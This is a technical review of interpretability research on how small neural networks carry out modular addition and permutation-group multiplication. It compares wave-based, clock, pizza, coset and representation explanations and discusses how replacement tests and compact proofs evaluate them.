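Gromov also trained networks with this architecture and found periodic weights whose phases approximately followed the formula's rule. They followed it more closely with AdamW, a widely used training method, than with plain gradient descent. Training adjusts the phases together so that the leftover terms cancel better than they do with random phases, and the trained networks reached perfect accuracy at a smaller width than the networks built from the formula. Their weights were also less purely periodic than the formula's, which Gromov attributed to noise.

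For ReLU networks, at least some of that difference may be structure. Swaroop trained networks with 256 ReLU neurons and found that the input weights looked more like square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, than like cosines. The phase rule held almost exactly for the neurons with clearly periodic weights, and removing the other neurons changed accuracy by 0.0004 on average. In the written network with 256 ReLU neurons, using square waves for the input weights raised accuracy from 97.9% to 98.5%.

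The square wave is also an approximation. A perfect square wave contains a wave at three times its main frequency, a third as strong as the main wave, while a cosine contains only the main wave. In Swaroop's widest networks, the ratio of these strengths was 0.22, so the trained shape is between the two. By contrast, He et al. found that cosines fit their trained ReLU weights almost perfectly. They used a smaller p than Swaroop, trained on every pair of numbers and applied the same input weights to both numbers, but nobody seems to have tested which of these differences matters.

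Sharing the input weights also forces φ₁ and φ₂ to be equal. Some of the leftovers contain only the difference φ₁ − φ₂, so they no longer cancel. He and colleagues show that, with squaring, this produces false peaks at 2a and 2b, which rise half as far above the remaining scores as the true peak does. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the scores are proportional to 1.5 for the right answer, 0.25 for the false peaks at 1 and 3, and −1 for the rest. A rebuild with separate phases would give the same answers without these peaks, so only a comparison of the full scores would reveal the mistake.

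Swaroop then rebuilt particular trained networks. For each neuron, the procedure reads off the main frequency and the three phases, replaces the weights with ideal waves, and sets all strengths to one and all biases to zero. The frequencies and phases come from the original network, so this is not a clean-room rebuild. Applying the procedure to random weights gave only chance accuracy, so the procedure does not create the algorithm by itself.

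Networks trained with 30% of their labels corrupted scored 0.40% on held-out pairs, while their rebuilds, with square input waves and cosine output waves, scored 95.8%. Swaroop concludes that the networks had largely encoded the right algorithm even though they could not use it successfully. That seems right about the frequencies and phases, but the rebuilds are very poor copies of the original networks' behaviour. Given those accuracies, a rebuild and its original can agree on at most about 4.6% of the held-out pairs. An explanation of the original would also have to cover the weights that the procedure discarded, since they make it fail.

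The procedure failed on networks that used tanh, an S-shaped function, in place of ReLU. The original networks scored 99.6%, but their rebuilds scored 0.8%. Each output phase either followed the usual rule or differed from it by a half turn. Swaroop leaves the reason open, but the biases are a plausible cause. Without a bias, tanh has no part that behaves like a square, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). A bias would create such a part, with a sign that depends on the sign of the bias, but the rebuild sets every bias to zero.

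### Why training might lead to these weights

Many other weights would solve the task. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that works as a lookup table, with two neurons for every pair of inputs. It needs 18,818 neurons for p = 97, always gives the right answer and has no preferred frequencies. Trained networks could in principle do something like this, so the fact that they use waves needs an explanation.

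Morwani and colleagues base theirs on the margin, which is the smallest lead, across all inputs, of the right answer's score over the highest wrong answer's score. Scaling up the weights increases this lead, so they compare networks with the same total weight size. According to an earlier theorem, when training includes a very weak penalty on weight size, the margin of the best possible solution approaches the largest possible margin.

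They prove that if a network uses squaring, has at least 4(p − 1) neurons and has the largest possible margin, then each active neuron has a single frequency, its three waves have equal strength, and its output phase is the sum of its input phases. Every frequency also appears in the network. Gromov's weights have this form. A network with 4(p − 1) neurons has eight per frequency, the number used above for exact cancellation.

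A neuron contributes most when it uses a single frequency. Its contribution at each frequency depends on the product of three strengths, one for each set of weights, while the limit on weight size applies to the sum of their squares. Splitting a neuron evenly between two frequencies divides each strength by √2 and each product by about 2.8, so the two products together give only 71% of the original contribution.

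The theorem has important limits: it uses an unusual measure of weight size, assumes that training covers every pair of numbers, and describes the best solution, which gradient descent may not reach. When Morwani and colleagues trained ReLU networks with the standard penalty, the main frequency carried only about 90% of the power in a typical neuron's input weights. That share would be 100% for a cosine and about 81% for a perfect square wave, so their result is at least consistent with Swaroop's.

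He and colleagues criticize the unusual penalty and study the training process. Their analysis uses squaring and small random starting weights, so every neuron begins as a mixture of frequencies, which grow side by side. A frequency grows faster if it starts stronger and its phases are already close to the required relation, and the fastest one eventually dominates. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) covers a related case in which the encoding of the numbers makes some frequencies stronger than others, and the network learns the strongest first.

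However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a single neuron on this task doesn't always end in a single frequency, and that this happens under several versions of the training process. The margin theorem can still be true because it concerns the best wide network, but it doesn't guarantee that every trained neuron will match the formula.

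### Multiplication and polynomials

The same method works for other operations that reduce to addition. To compute a² + b² modulo p, Gromov replaces a and b in the input waves with their squares. For (a + b)², he changes the output waves instead, using the square root of c. This second formula gets only about 51% of inputs right, because most squares have two square roots modulo p and the formula uses one, while the trained network's activations show both.

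Gromov had no formula for multiplication, but *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives one that uses logarithms. Modulo 5, the powers 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so the logarithms of 3 and 4 are 3 and 2. These add up to 5, which is 1 modulo 4, and 2¹ = 2 is 3 × 4 modulo 5. Reordering the inputs by logarithm therefore turns multiplication into addition modulo p − 1, and a separate neuron handles zero. Networks trained on multiplication also have periodic weights when their inputs are put in this order.

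The paper also gives weights for sums of more than two numbers, but the required width grows exponentially with the number of terms because there are many more leftovers to cancel. Combining the two constructions gives a network for any polynomial in a and b. One set of subnetworks computes each term as a product, a sharpening step makes each result close to a single number, and another subnetwork adds the results. Networks built this way scored 100% on all six examples tested, including 2a⁴b + a²b² + 3ab³ modulo 97.

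According to the paper, ordinary training cannot learn any of those six. So the fact that hand-written weights work is not evidence that training would find them. Gromov's hand-written network shows that the wave formula, with frequencies and phases he chose, is sufficient for addition in this architecture. The evidence that trained networks use the formula comes from the comparison with their weights.

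*Grokking Modular Polynomials* proposes that training succeeds when the task has the form h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)), where each function takes a single number. A network trained on half of all pairs learned (4a + b²)³ modulo 97 perfectly, but when ab was added to the polynomial, accuracy on unseen pairs was 2.27%. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found a similar pattern in transformers, which had trouble with terms that mix a and b but easily learned polynomials that factorize through a + b or a − b. The transformers also learned ab + a + b, which fits the proposal because it equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, essentially a multiplication.

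The boundary is less sharp than these examples suggest. When b was subtracted from (5a³ + 2b⁴)² modulo 97, accuracy on unseen pairs fell only from 100% to 72%. Gromov's network reached about 97% accuracy on a² + b² + ab, but only when trained on most of the possible pairs. He concluded from the remaining gap between training and test loss that the network had not learned all the right features.

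## Putting the formula inside a trained modular-addition network

Another way to test whether a trained network adds with waves is to insert the predicted waves into it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this to several parts of a small transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

### The network and its explanation

The transformer adds modulo 113. It reads three symbols, a, b and "=", and scores every possible answer at the "=" position. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with a penalty on large weights, and tested it on the rest. It memorized the training pairs early and became almost perfectly accurate on the others after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

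An embedding turns each number into a list of 128 values. Four attention heads then copy information about a and b to the position of the "=". Each head mixes the two numbers in proportions that can depend on the numbers themselves. A layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes the mixture, and the output weights turn the neurons' activations into 113 scores.

According to the explanation, the embedding represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa) at a few frequencies, where w is again 2πk/113, and does the same for b. The attention heads and the ReLU layer combine these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). From these, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) for each possible answer c and add up the values across frequencies, so the right answer gets the highest score, as in Gromov's network.

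The explanation does not predict which frequencies the network will use. Nanda and colleagues found five in the trained weights (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which they called the key frequencies. They also trained four networks from other random starting points, and each used three or four frequencies, mostly different ones.

The difficult step is multiplication, because cos(w(a + b)) equals cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). An attention head can multiply because its mixing proportions depend on the inputs. Suppose a head gives a the share ½ + γ(cos(wa) − cos(wb)), gives b the rest, and copies sin(wa) and sin(wb) in those proportions. The result is:

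½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) + γ(cos(wa) − cos(wb))(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

Multiplying out the second term gives −γ sin(w(a + b)), plus leftovers that each depend on only one of the two numbers. Formulas of this kind, with phases fitted to each head, explained between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance in the heads' proportions. (Variance explained is the share of the variation across inputs that a formula accounts for. An exact formula explains 100%, and a constant explains none.)

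Only two of the four attention heads multiply, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two depend on the inputs in opposite ways, so their products cancel and they only amplify the embedding. The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 therefore seem to come from the ReLU layer.

### Replacing one part at a time

Nanda and colleagues tested replacements at every stage from the attention heads to the final scores. The original network's loss on unseen pairs was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

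| Part | Replacement | Taken from the original | Loss (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped function in the attention heads | Straight line | Best-fitting slope | 2.12 |
| 433 of the 512 neurons | Polynomials in waves of one frequency | Frequency and coefficients for each neuron | 2.48 |
| Neurons, stricter version | Only the waves in a + b | Frequencies and coefficients | 0.55 |
| Activations passed to the output weights | Only their components along ten directions | The ten directions | 1.19 |
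| Final scores | Only the components at key frequencies | Those components | 0.72 |
| Final scores, stricter version | Five waves cos(w(a + b − c)) | Five frequencies and five coefficients | 0.47 |

Each head uses an S-shaped function to turn the difference between two numbers into a mixing proportion. A straight line explained 97.5% of the variance in the function's output, and replacing the function with this line slightly reduced the loss.

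Nanda and colleagues fitted each ReLU neuron's activations with a degree-two polynomial whose terms, such as cos(wa)cos(wb), use a single frequency. For 433 neurons, the polynomial explained over 85% of the variance. Replacing these neurons' activations with their polynomials, while leaving the other 79 neurons unchanged, raised the loss by 3%. When they kept only the parts of the polynomials proportional to cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), the loss fell by 77%.

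The output weights form a table with 113 rows and 512 columns. Ten waves over the possible answers, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduce the table with an error below 0.55% of its overall size. Each wave is paired with a direction, a weighted combination of the 512 neurons. According to the explanation, these combinations should be multiples of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), and such multiples explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of each combination's variance. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, while removing only those directions raised it to 5.27, above the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

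The last replacement is the most demanding. It covers about 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of a, b and c. A sum of five waves with five fitted coefficients explained 95% of the variance in these scores.

The other replacements take many more numbers from the original network. The ten directions contain 5,120 numbers, which the explanation doesn't specify. Even if each polynomial had only four coefficients, 433 neurons would need 1,732 of them. The five-wave formula is therefore the best evidence about what the network computes, because five coefficients can hold little hidden structure. But it replaces the network's whole output, so it doesn't show where the computation happens. The neuron polynomials do show this, though they require many more fitted numbers.

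Each row of the table is also a separate test, and none of these tests replaced the embedding. Small errors in one replaced part might be harmless when the next part is original but add up when both are replaced.

### Why the loss fell

Nanda and colleagues take the network's better performance with the approximation inside it as support for their explanation. If the discarded 5% of the variance contained something the network relied on, removing it should have raised the loss. The four networks with other starting points behaved the same way. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered their losses from 2.05–2.33 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.55–0.62 × 10⁻⁷, while removing the key frequencies made them worse than chance.

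But an exact copy would have the same loss as the original, so a fall in loss also shows that the substitute is not an exact copy. The five-wave formula depends only on a + b − c, so it is equally confident about every pair of numbers. The original network is more confident about some pairs than others, and the formula can't predict which.

The loss could also fall when the explanation is wrong. Suppose the right answer leads a particular wrong answer by 18 points on one pair and by 22 on another. The contribution to the loss is roughly e⁻¹⁸ for the first pair and e⁻²² for the second, an average of 7.8 × 10⁻⁹. If both leads were 20, the average would be 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, or 73% less. The pair with the smaller lead dominates the average, so evening out the leads lowers the loss even if their mean stays the same.

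For any network that does modular addition, if we line up its scores by their distance from the right answer and average them over all pairs, the average loss can't rise. Fitting the five waves by least squares does this averaging and then drops every frequency except five, so we would expect some of the improvement whatever the network was doing. The more informative results are that five of the 56 possible frequencies were enough and that the formula explained 95% of the variance.

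The changes in loss are also tiny in absolute terms. If all the wrong answers had equal scores, a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ would mean that the right answer leads by about 20 points, and the five-wave formula would increase this lead to 21.6. The share of loss recovered, measured against the ablation of the ten directions, rounds to 100% for every row of the table. It would round to 100% even if the loss nearly quadrupled, as it did (to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷) when Nanda and colleagues removed a path that carries information around the ReLU layer. They reasonably treated the path as unimportant, since accuracy did not change. By the same standard, the formula's reduction of the loss to 0.47 × 10⁻⁷ is not a large improvement.

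### How the ReLU layer can do the multiplication

The neuron polynomials go into the network after the ReLU, so they describe the neurons' outputs but not how the neurons compute them. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of the earlier account in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They explain the ReLU layer in a simpler transformer that adds modulo 59 and always mixes a and b in equal proportions. Its attention heads can't multiply, so the ReLU layer must do the multiplication.

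Each neuron in this network receives the average of a wave in a and the same wave in b:

½(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

The second factor contains a + b, but the angle is half as large as it should be, so the layer has to double it. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron's output weights form the wave cos(wc + 2φ), whose phase is twice the input phase. This is Gromov's phase rule with both input phases equal. If a layer had infinitely many neurons, with phases spread evenly around the circle, their total contribution would be an integral:

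∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

An integral is the area under a curve, and a finite layer approximates it with rectangles, one per neuron. The neuron's phase sets the rectangle's position, its activation times its output wave sets the height, and the overall size of its weights sets the width. For example, when a + b and c are both zero, the exact area is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons with rectangles of equal width give 0.785, and sixteen give 0.693.

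The remaining factor, cos(w(a − b)/2), is the same for every neuron with a given frequency. Its absolute value multiplies the total, because the integral doesn't change when the input to the ReLU changes sign.

The trained weights fit this account well. The network's key frequencies are 12, 18, 21 and 22, and most neurons have a single main frequency that explains over 96% of the variance in their inputs. Yip and colleagues ran every input and compared the sum over neurons with the integral. The average error was between 3% and 5% of the integral's average size.

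They also describe the phases as roughly evenly spaced, but the evidence for this is weak. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases have a mean of 0.054 radians and a standard deviation of 0.049. Random points on a circle also have gaps whose mean and standard deviation are about equal. In 54 of 100 other networks checked, the mean exceeded the standard deviation, which is close to what random phases would produce.

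The small errors are better evidence that the network does something more organized. A mean gap of 0.054 implies about 116 neurons at frequency 12. If that many neurons had random phases and equal weights, they would miss the integral by about 25% on average, but the actual error is 5%. Training seems to have coordinated the phases and weights in a way that the gaps alone don't show.

### A guarantee without running every input

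Running every input shows that the integral is accurate, but this test doesn't require understanding the layer. Yip and colleagues therefore derived a bound on the error from the weights alone. This approach comes from work on compact proofs, in which researchers judge an explanation by how much it reduces the computation needed to check the network.

The curve under the integral never has a slope steeper than 2, so at a distance x from a neuron's phase, it can differ from the height of that neuron's rectangle by at most 2x. Adding up these worst cases, with an allowance for neurons that don't follow the phase rule exactly, gives one limit on the total difference that holds for all values of a, b and c. The amount of computation this takes grows with the number of neurons plus p, whereas testing every input means running the whole layer p² times.

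| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Guaranteed limit | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

An explanation that always predicted zero would have an error of 100%, so these limits are somewhat informative, but they are 10 to 16 times larger than the actual errors. Rectangles that cover too much of the curve in one region partly offset those that cover too little in the next, and Yip and colleagues don't know how to compute this effect efficiently. The limits also apply to only part of the layer's output, so they don't guarantee that the network's answers are right.

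The account fits some networks better than others. Of 151 networks trained the same way, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, and 78 of those 100 followed the phase rule closely at every key frequency. Another 27 networks had fewer than ten mismatched neurons. Yip and colleagues conclude that numerical integration appears in most trained networks. That seems fair as an approximation, though only about half the networks met both conditions in full.

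They also present their work as opening the last black box in modular addition networks. This overstates the result, because all the networks they analysed have fixed attention. The integral is a natural candidate explanation for the three frequencies in Nanda's network that no attention head multiplies, but testing it would require analysing that network's weights.

### Small waves that change the scores

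The integral predicts scores of the form |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)). This formula explained 86% of the variance in the actual scores. Surprisingly, the formula without the first factor explained 98%.

Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a smaller wave in each neuron's input, usually at twice the main frequency. ReLU(t) equals ½(t + |t|). The t part cancels across neurons for the main wave, as in the networks that He and colleagues studied, but not for the smaller wave, because the smaller wave and the neuron's output wave both contain 2φ. This remaining part adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)) to the scores.

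When w(a − b) is half a turn, |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is zero, so the main wave contributes nothing. But −cos(w(a − b)) is then at its maximum of 1, so the smaller wave helps most on the pairs where the main wave is weakest. When Yip and colleagues looked only at the contribution of the |t| part, the predicted formula explained 99% of the variance and the simpler one explained 85%.

A substitute that keeps only the main frequencies and leaves out small components could explain more than 96% of the variance in most neurons' inputs and answer every pair correctly, but still give scores of the wrong form.

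### Two methods with the same accuracy

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) treat the two formulas as signs of different algorithms. In the clock algorithm, which they attribute to Nanda's network, the network places a and b on a circle and adds their angles. In the pizza algorithm, it averages the two points and uses the direction of the midpoint to find the answer. The clock algorithm requires multiplication, while the pizza algorithm requires only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily produce.

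The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The same weakness causes the false peaks that He and colleagues found in networks with shared input weights. With squaring in place of ReLU, the first factor in the score becomes cos²(w(a − b)/2), and multiplying out the score produces the false peaks at 2a and 2b.

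Both types of network reach perfect accuracy. Zhong and colleagues took a network with fixed attention and reduced its embedding to a single circle (one frequency). The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%. Yip and colleagues reported 98% for the clock formula, which is compatible with this result because they used the complete network, including the smaller waves that a single circle leaves out.

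A formula that is a good substitute for one network therefore need not describe another, equally accurate network. The clock formula would pass several of Nanda's tests even in a perfect pizza network. The average of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| over all pairs is about 0.64, so fitting the clock formula to pizza scores gives 0.64 cos(w(a + b − c)). This substitute gives the correct answer for every pair and explains 81% of the variance in the pizza scores. Its loss is no higher than the original network's because it averages the scores over pairs.

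*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same figure from artificial scores, where each formula explained 81% of the variance in scores generated from the other. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues found for the clock formula is therefore weaker evidence for that formula than it looks, since the wrong formula could have reached 81%.

A better test is to fit one formula and then see whether adding the other improves the fit. In the modulo-31 addition networks that *Grokking Can Be Steered* examines, adding the pizza formula to the clock formula raised the variance explained by at most 0.0012. That is close to the 0.001 increase for noise and far below the 0.19 increase for artificial pizza scores, so these networks show no sign of the pizza algorithm.

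### Are they one algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that a number's remainders for suitable smaller moduli determine its remainder for their product. For instance, 91 is 7 × 13. Several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

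Combining frequencies narrows down the answer in a similar way, even though a prime such as 113 has no smaller moduli to use. Each frequency picks out a group of plausible answers, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset, and only the right answer is in all the groups.

They prove that the number of frequencies needed to give the right answer a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their theorem implies that with four random frequencies, the right answer scores 4 and has at least an even chance of beating every wrong answer by more than 0.4 points. This is consistent with the three to five frequencies in Nanda's networks.

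To test the theory, McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons' inputs with fitted sine waves in many trained networks. In networks without attention, they could replace the inputs to every neuron in up to four layers and keep 100% accuracy on unseen pairs. In transformers, simple waves in a and b fitted the first layer well, but later layers also needed waves in a + b. After adjusting for differences in frequency, they found that first-layer neurons from clock and pizza networks looked much the same.

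These results are good evidence that the networks have something important in common. However, the shared algorithm specifies only that each frequency narrows down the answer, not how the network combines a and b. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. Their theory is compatible with the distinction that Zhong and colleagues draw. Keeping 100% accuracy is also weak evidence that a formula's details are right, because the clock formula could keep 100% accuracy in a pizza network.

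Later papers still use both names. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) places the difference in the attention step, where a clock adds the angles of the two embeddings and a pizza adds their vectors. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies modular multiplication, presents the clock and the pizza as alternatives but also says that a 2025 paper unified the known addition algorithms.

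The distinction between clocks and pizzas still matters when rebuilding one of these networks, because a clock needs attention heads that multiply, while a pizza can have fixed attention if its ReLU neurons follow the phase rule. Knowing the algorithm they share isn't enough to decide which to build. McCracken and colleagues don't yet know how many neurons each frequency needs, or why networks with a trained embedding use only a handful of frequencies while networks with one hidden layer and no embedding use all of them.

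## Group multiplication, where two explanations fitted the same networks

The clock and the pizza both use waves to add. Researchers disagreed more deeply when they moved from addition to permutations. Two teams trained the same kind of network and published explanations that use different parts of group theory. A third team then argued that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine.

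### Permutations, matrices and cosets

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. The rule must be associative, meaning (ab)c equals a(bc). One element, the identity, changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. Addition modulo p is a simple example. Another is S5, whose 120 elements are the permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. The product ab means doing b and then a. The order matters, unlike in addition. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while the opposite order gives CAB.

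A representation assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For three objects, the matrix with rows (0 1 0), (1 0 0) and (0 0 1) swaps the first two places, and the matrix with rows (1 0 0), (0 0 1) and (0 1 0) swaps the last two. Applying the first swap and then the second turns ABC into BCA. The matrix for this combination is the product of the two, with the second swap's matrix on the left, and has rows (0 1 0), (0 0 1) and (1 0 0). The trace of such a matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the number of objects that stay in place, so the trace of this product is zero.

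All these matrices leave a list of equal numbers unchanged. Setting that direction aside leaves a smaller representation, called the standard representation, which for S5 consists of 4 × 4 matrices. The trace of each matrix is the number of objects that stay in place minus one. The standard representation is irreducible, meaning that it doesn't split into smaller representations. The sign representation assigns 1 to a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number.

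A subgroup is a group inside a larger one, such as the 24 permutations in S5 that leave the object in place 5 where it is. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation gives a coset. Suppose the fixed permutation swaps the objects in places 1 and 5. Applying it first gives the coset of 24 permutations that move the object in place 1 to place 5, and applying it last gives the coset of 24 that move the object in place 5 to place 1.

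### The explanation with matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to compute ab from a and b. Their main network has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and scores each of the 120 possible answers in S5. Everything before the ReLU is linear, so each neuron in effect adds one weight for a to one weight for b, as in Gromov's network.

According to their explanation, the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) in some representation ρ, and the ReLU layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab). The output weights then compute the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) for each answer c. This trace is largest when abc⁻¹ is the identity, that is, when c = ab. For addition modulo p, each frequency is a representation by rotation matrices, and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), the clock formula.

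In the standard representation of S5, the right answer scores 4. No wrong answer scores more than 2, because two permutations that agree on four objects must also agree on the fifth. The ten answers that score 2 differ from the right one by a single swap, so they have the opposite sign. A network that also uses the sign representation can therefore increase the right answer's lead over these ten.

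Chughtai and colleagues found both the sign and the standard representation in the network. Together, the two representations accounted for almost all the variance in the weights for a and b. The traces in these representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and using only those traces lowered the loss by 70%. The neurons fell into separate groups, with 7 for the sign representation, 119 for the standard representation and 2 that never fired.

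They then removed the components of the neurons' activations that correspond to ρ(ab) in the standard representation. This raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing (about 4.8). Replacing the neurons with the entries of the matrices lowered the loss by 70%. As with Nanda's transformer, this drop means the substitute isn't an exact copy.

The matrix multiplication is the least certain step. The entries of ρ(ab) explained only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons' activations, while those of ρ(a) and ρ(b) explained 76.7%. Chughtai and colleagues showed that the network's output does not depend on the ρ(a) and ρ(b) parts, so the small share for ρ(ab) doesn't contradict the explanation. But finding ρ(ab) in the activations doesn't show how a layer of ReLU neurons could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices.

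### The explanation with cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 128 networks for S5 and 100 for S6, the permutations of six objects. They noticed that the 120 permutations in S5 each contributed one of a few approximate values to a neuron's input before the ReLU. Permutations in the same coset of some subgroup contributed nearly the same value.

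They searched all 156 subgroups of S5 for the one that best fitted each neuron. Sorting the permutations by coset reduced the variation in over 99% of the neurons in both sets of networks, and nearly eliminated it in most neurons. Removing the neurons without this pattern did not change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

A typical neuron tests whether ab moves an object from one particular place to another, say from 1 to 5. Suppose b moves the object in place 1 to place k, and a moves the object in place m to place 5. Then ab moves an object from 1 to 5 exactly when k = m. The neuron can check this by giving the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4:

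activation = ReLU(value of m − value of k)

If k and m match, the activation is zero. If they don't, the difference is positive in half the cases, and the neuron fires. Its output weights lower the scores of the 24 answers that move an object from 1 to 5, relative to the others. In the other half, the difference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. Stander and colleagues suggest that other neurons with the signs reversed cover these cases. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify any permutation in S5.

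### Where the predictions agree and differ

Suppose that each of the 25 tests worked as a perfect switch. Each answer c would then lose one point for every move it makes that ab does not. The two explanations would give these scores:

| Moves that c shares with ab | Number of answers | Trace, standard representation | Score from cosets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | −3 |
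| 1 | 45 | 0 | −4 |
| 0 | 44 | −1 | −5 |

The columns differ by 4 in every row, so they give the same ranking, leads and loss. The trace and the cosets both count the objects on which ab and c agree. Stander and colleagues prove a more general link between coset counts and traces, and argue that a network counting cosets would produce the scores that Chughtai and colleagues observed.

Under the matrix explanation, a neuron can use any mixture of the 16 entries of ρ(a), so its weights could take 120 different values, one for each permutation. The coset explanation allows only five values, each shared by 24 permutations. The trained weights clearly have this five-value pattern, which the matrix explanation does not predict.

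Stander and colleagues give other evidence against the matrix explanation. S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, so the two do not correspond one to one. Neurons for one type of subgroup, the symmetries of a pentagon, used different representations in different training runs but behaved the same way. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with about zero for neurons whose subgroups were merely related. The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because different entries of an irreducible representation's matrices are also uncorrelated across the group.

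The coset explanation also has a gap. It allows adding 1 to all five values for a and subtracting 1 from all the values for b, because this would leave every activation unchanged. The shifted weights would contain a constant as well as the standard representation, yet trained neurons use a single irreducible representation. Stander and colleagues say they cannot explain why.

### A formula that includes both

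In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) prove that the two descriptions of a neuron are compatible. A neuron's weights have both properties, a single irreducible representation and constant values on cosets, when they come from a set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange, which the paper calls a ρ-set. For the standard representation of S5, the ρ-set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object. Projecting these vectors onto a line gives five values that sum to zero, like the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 above.

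They also explain what the ReLU layer does. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set, so the standard representation needs 25 neurons, all of which use the same five values. Since every answer c is a permutation, the positive and negative differences for its five moves sum to zero. The ReLU removes the negative differences, but the positive ones are enough to give the size of the mismatch. The circuit therefore works without the extra neurons that Stander and colleagues described.

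This formula gives different scores from the earlier explanations. If a and b are both the identity, then with the values above the right answer scores 0, an answer that swaps places 1 and 2 scores −2, and one that swaps places 1 and 5 scores −8. The trace and the perfect switches would score the two wrong answers equally, because both share three moves with the right one. In matrix terms, the network compares ρ(c) with ρ(a)Zρ(b), where Z is a fixed matrix that depends on the five values. Chughtai and colleagues' formula is the special case where Z is the identity matrix. This difference may account for some of the 15% of the variance that their traces left unexplained.

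The new explanation also solves a puzzle from the earlier work, which was why networks learned the standard representation much more often than another 4 × 4 representation, the standard one multiplied by the sign of the permutation. The smallest ρ-set for this other representation has ten vectors, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard representation.

### Edits that could not tell the explanations apart

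Stander and colleagues tested the coset explanation by editing their networks and checking whether accuracy changed as they expected. Wu and colleagues then made the same edits to networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the integers modulo 53 are the identity alone and the whole group, so these networks cannot use the coset method.

| Edit | Accuracy, S5 | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
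|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for a and b | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both sets of weights | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the weights for a only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

Every edit had the same kind of effect on both sets of networks. Stander and colleagues had presented the drop in loss from replacing the ReLU with an absolute value as something that only cosets explain. But the loss also fell in the addition networks, because the part of the ReLU that this replacement removes cancels across neurons in both tasks. The edits could have refuted the coset explanation, but their results are only weak evidence for it.

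### Proving a minimum accuracy

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that gives more complete explanations better scores. They used compact proofs, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A compact proof uses an explanation to establish a lower bound on the original network's accuracy over all inputs, with less computation than running the network on every input. The program that computes the bound must be valid for any network and any explanation, so a wrong explanation can make the bound uselessly low but can't raise it above the network's true accuracy.

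The reduction in computation makes this a test of the explanation. Yip and colleagues criticize the original account of the pizza network for describing the ReLU layer by listing its output for every input, which compresses nothing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation, whatever method produced it.

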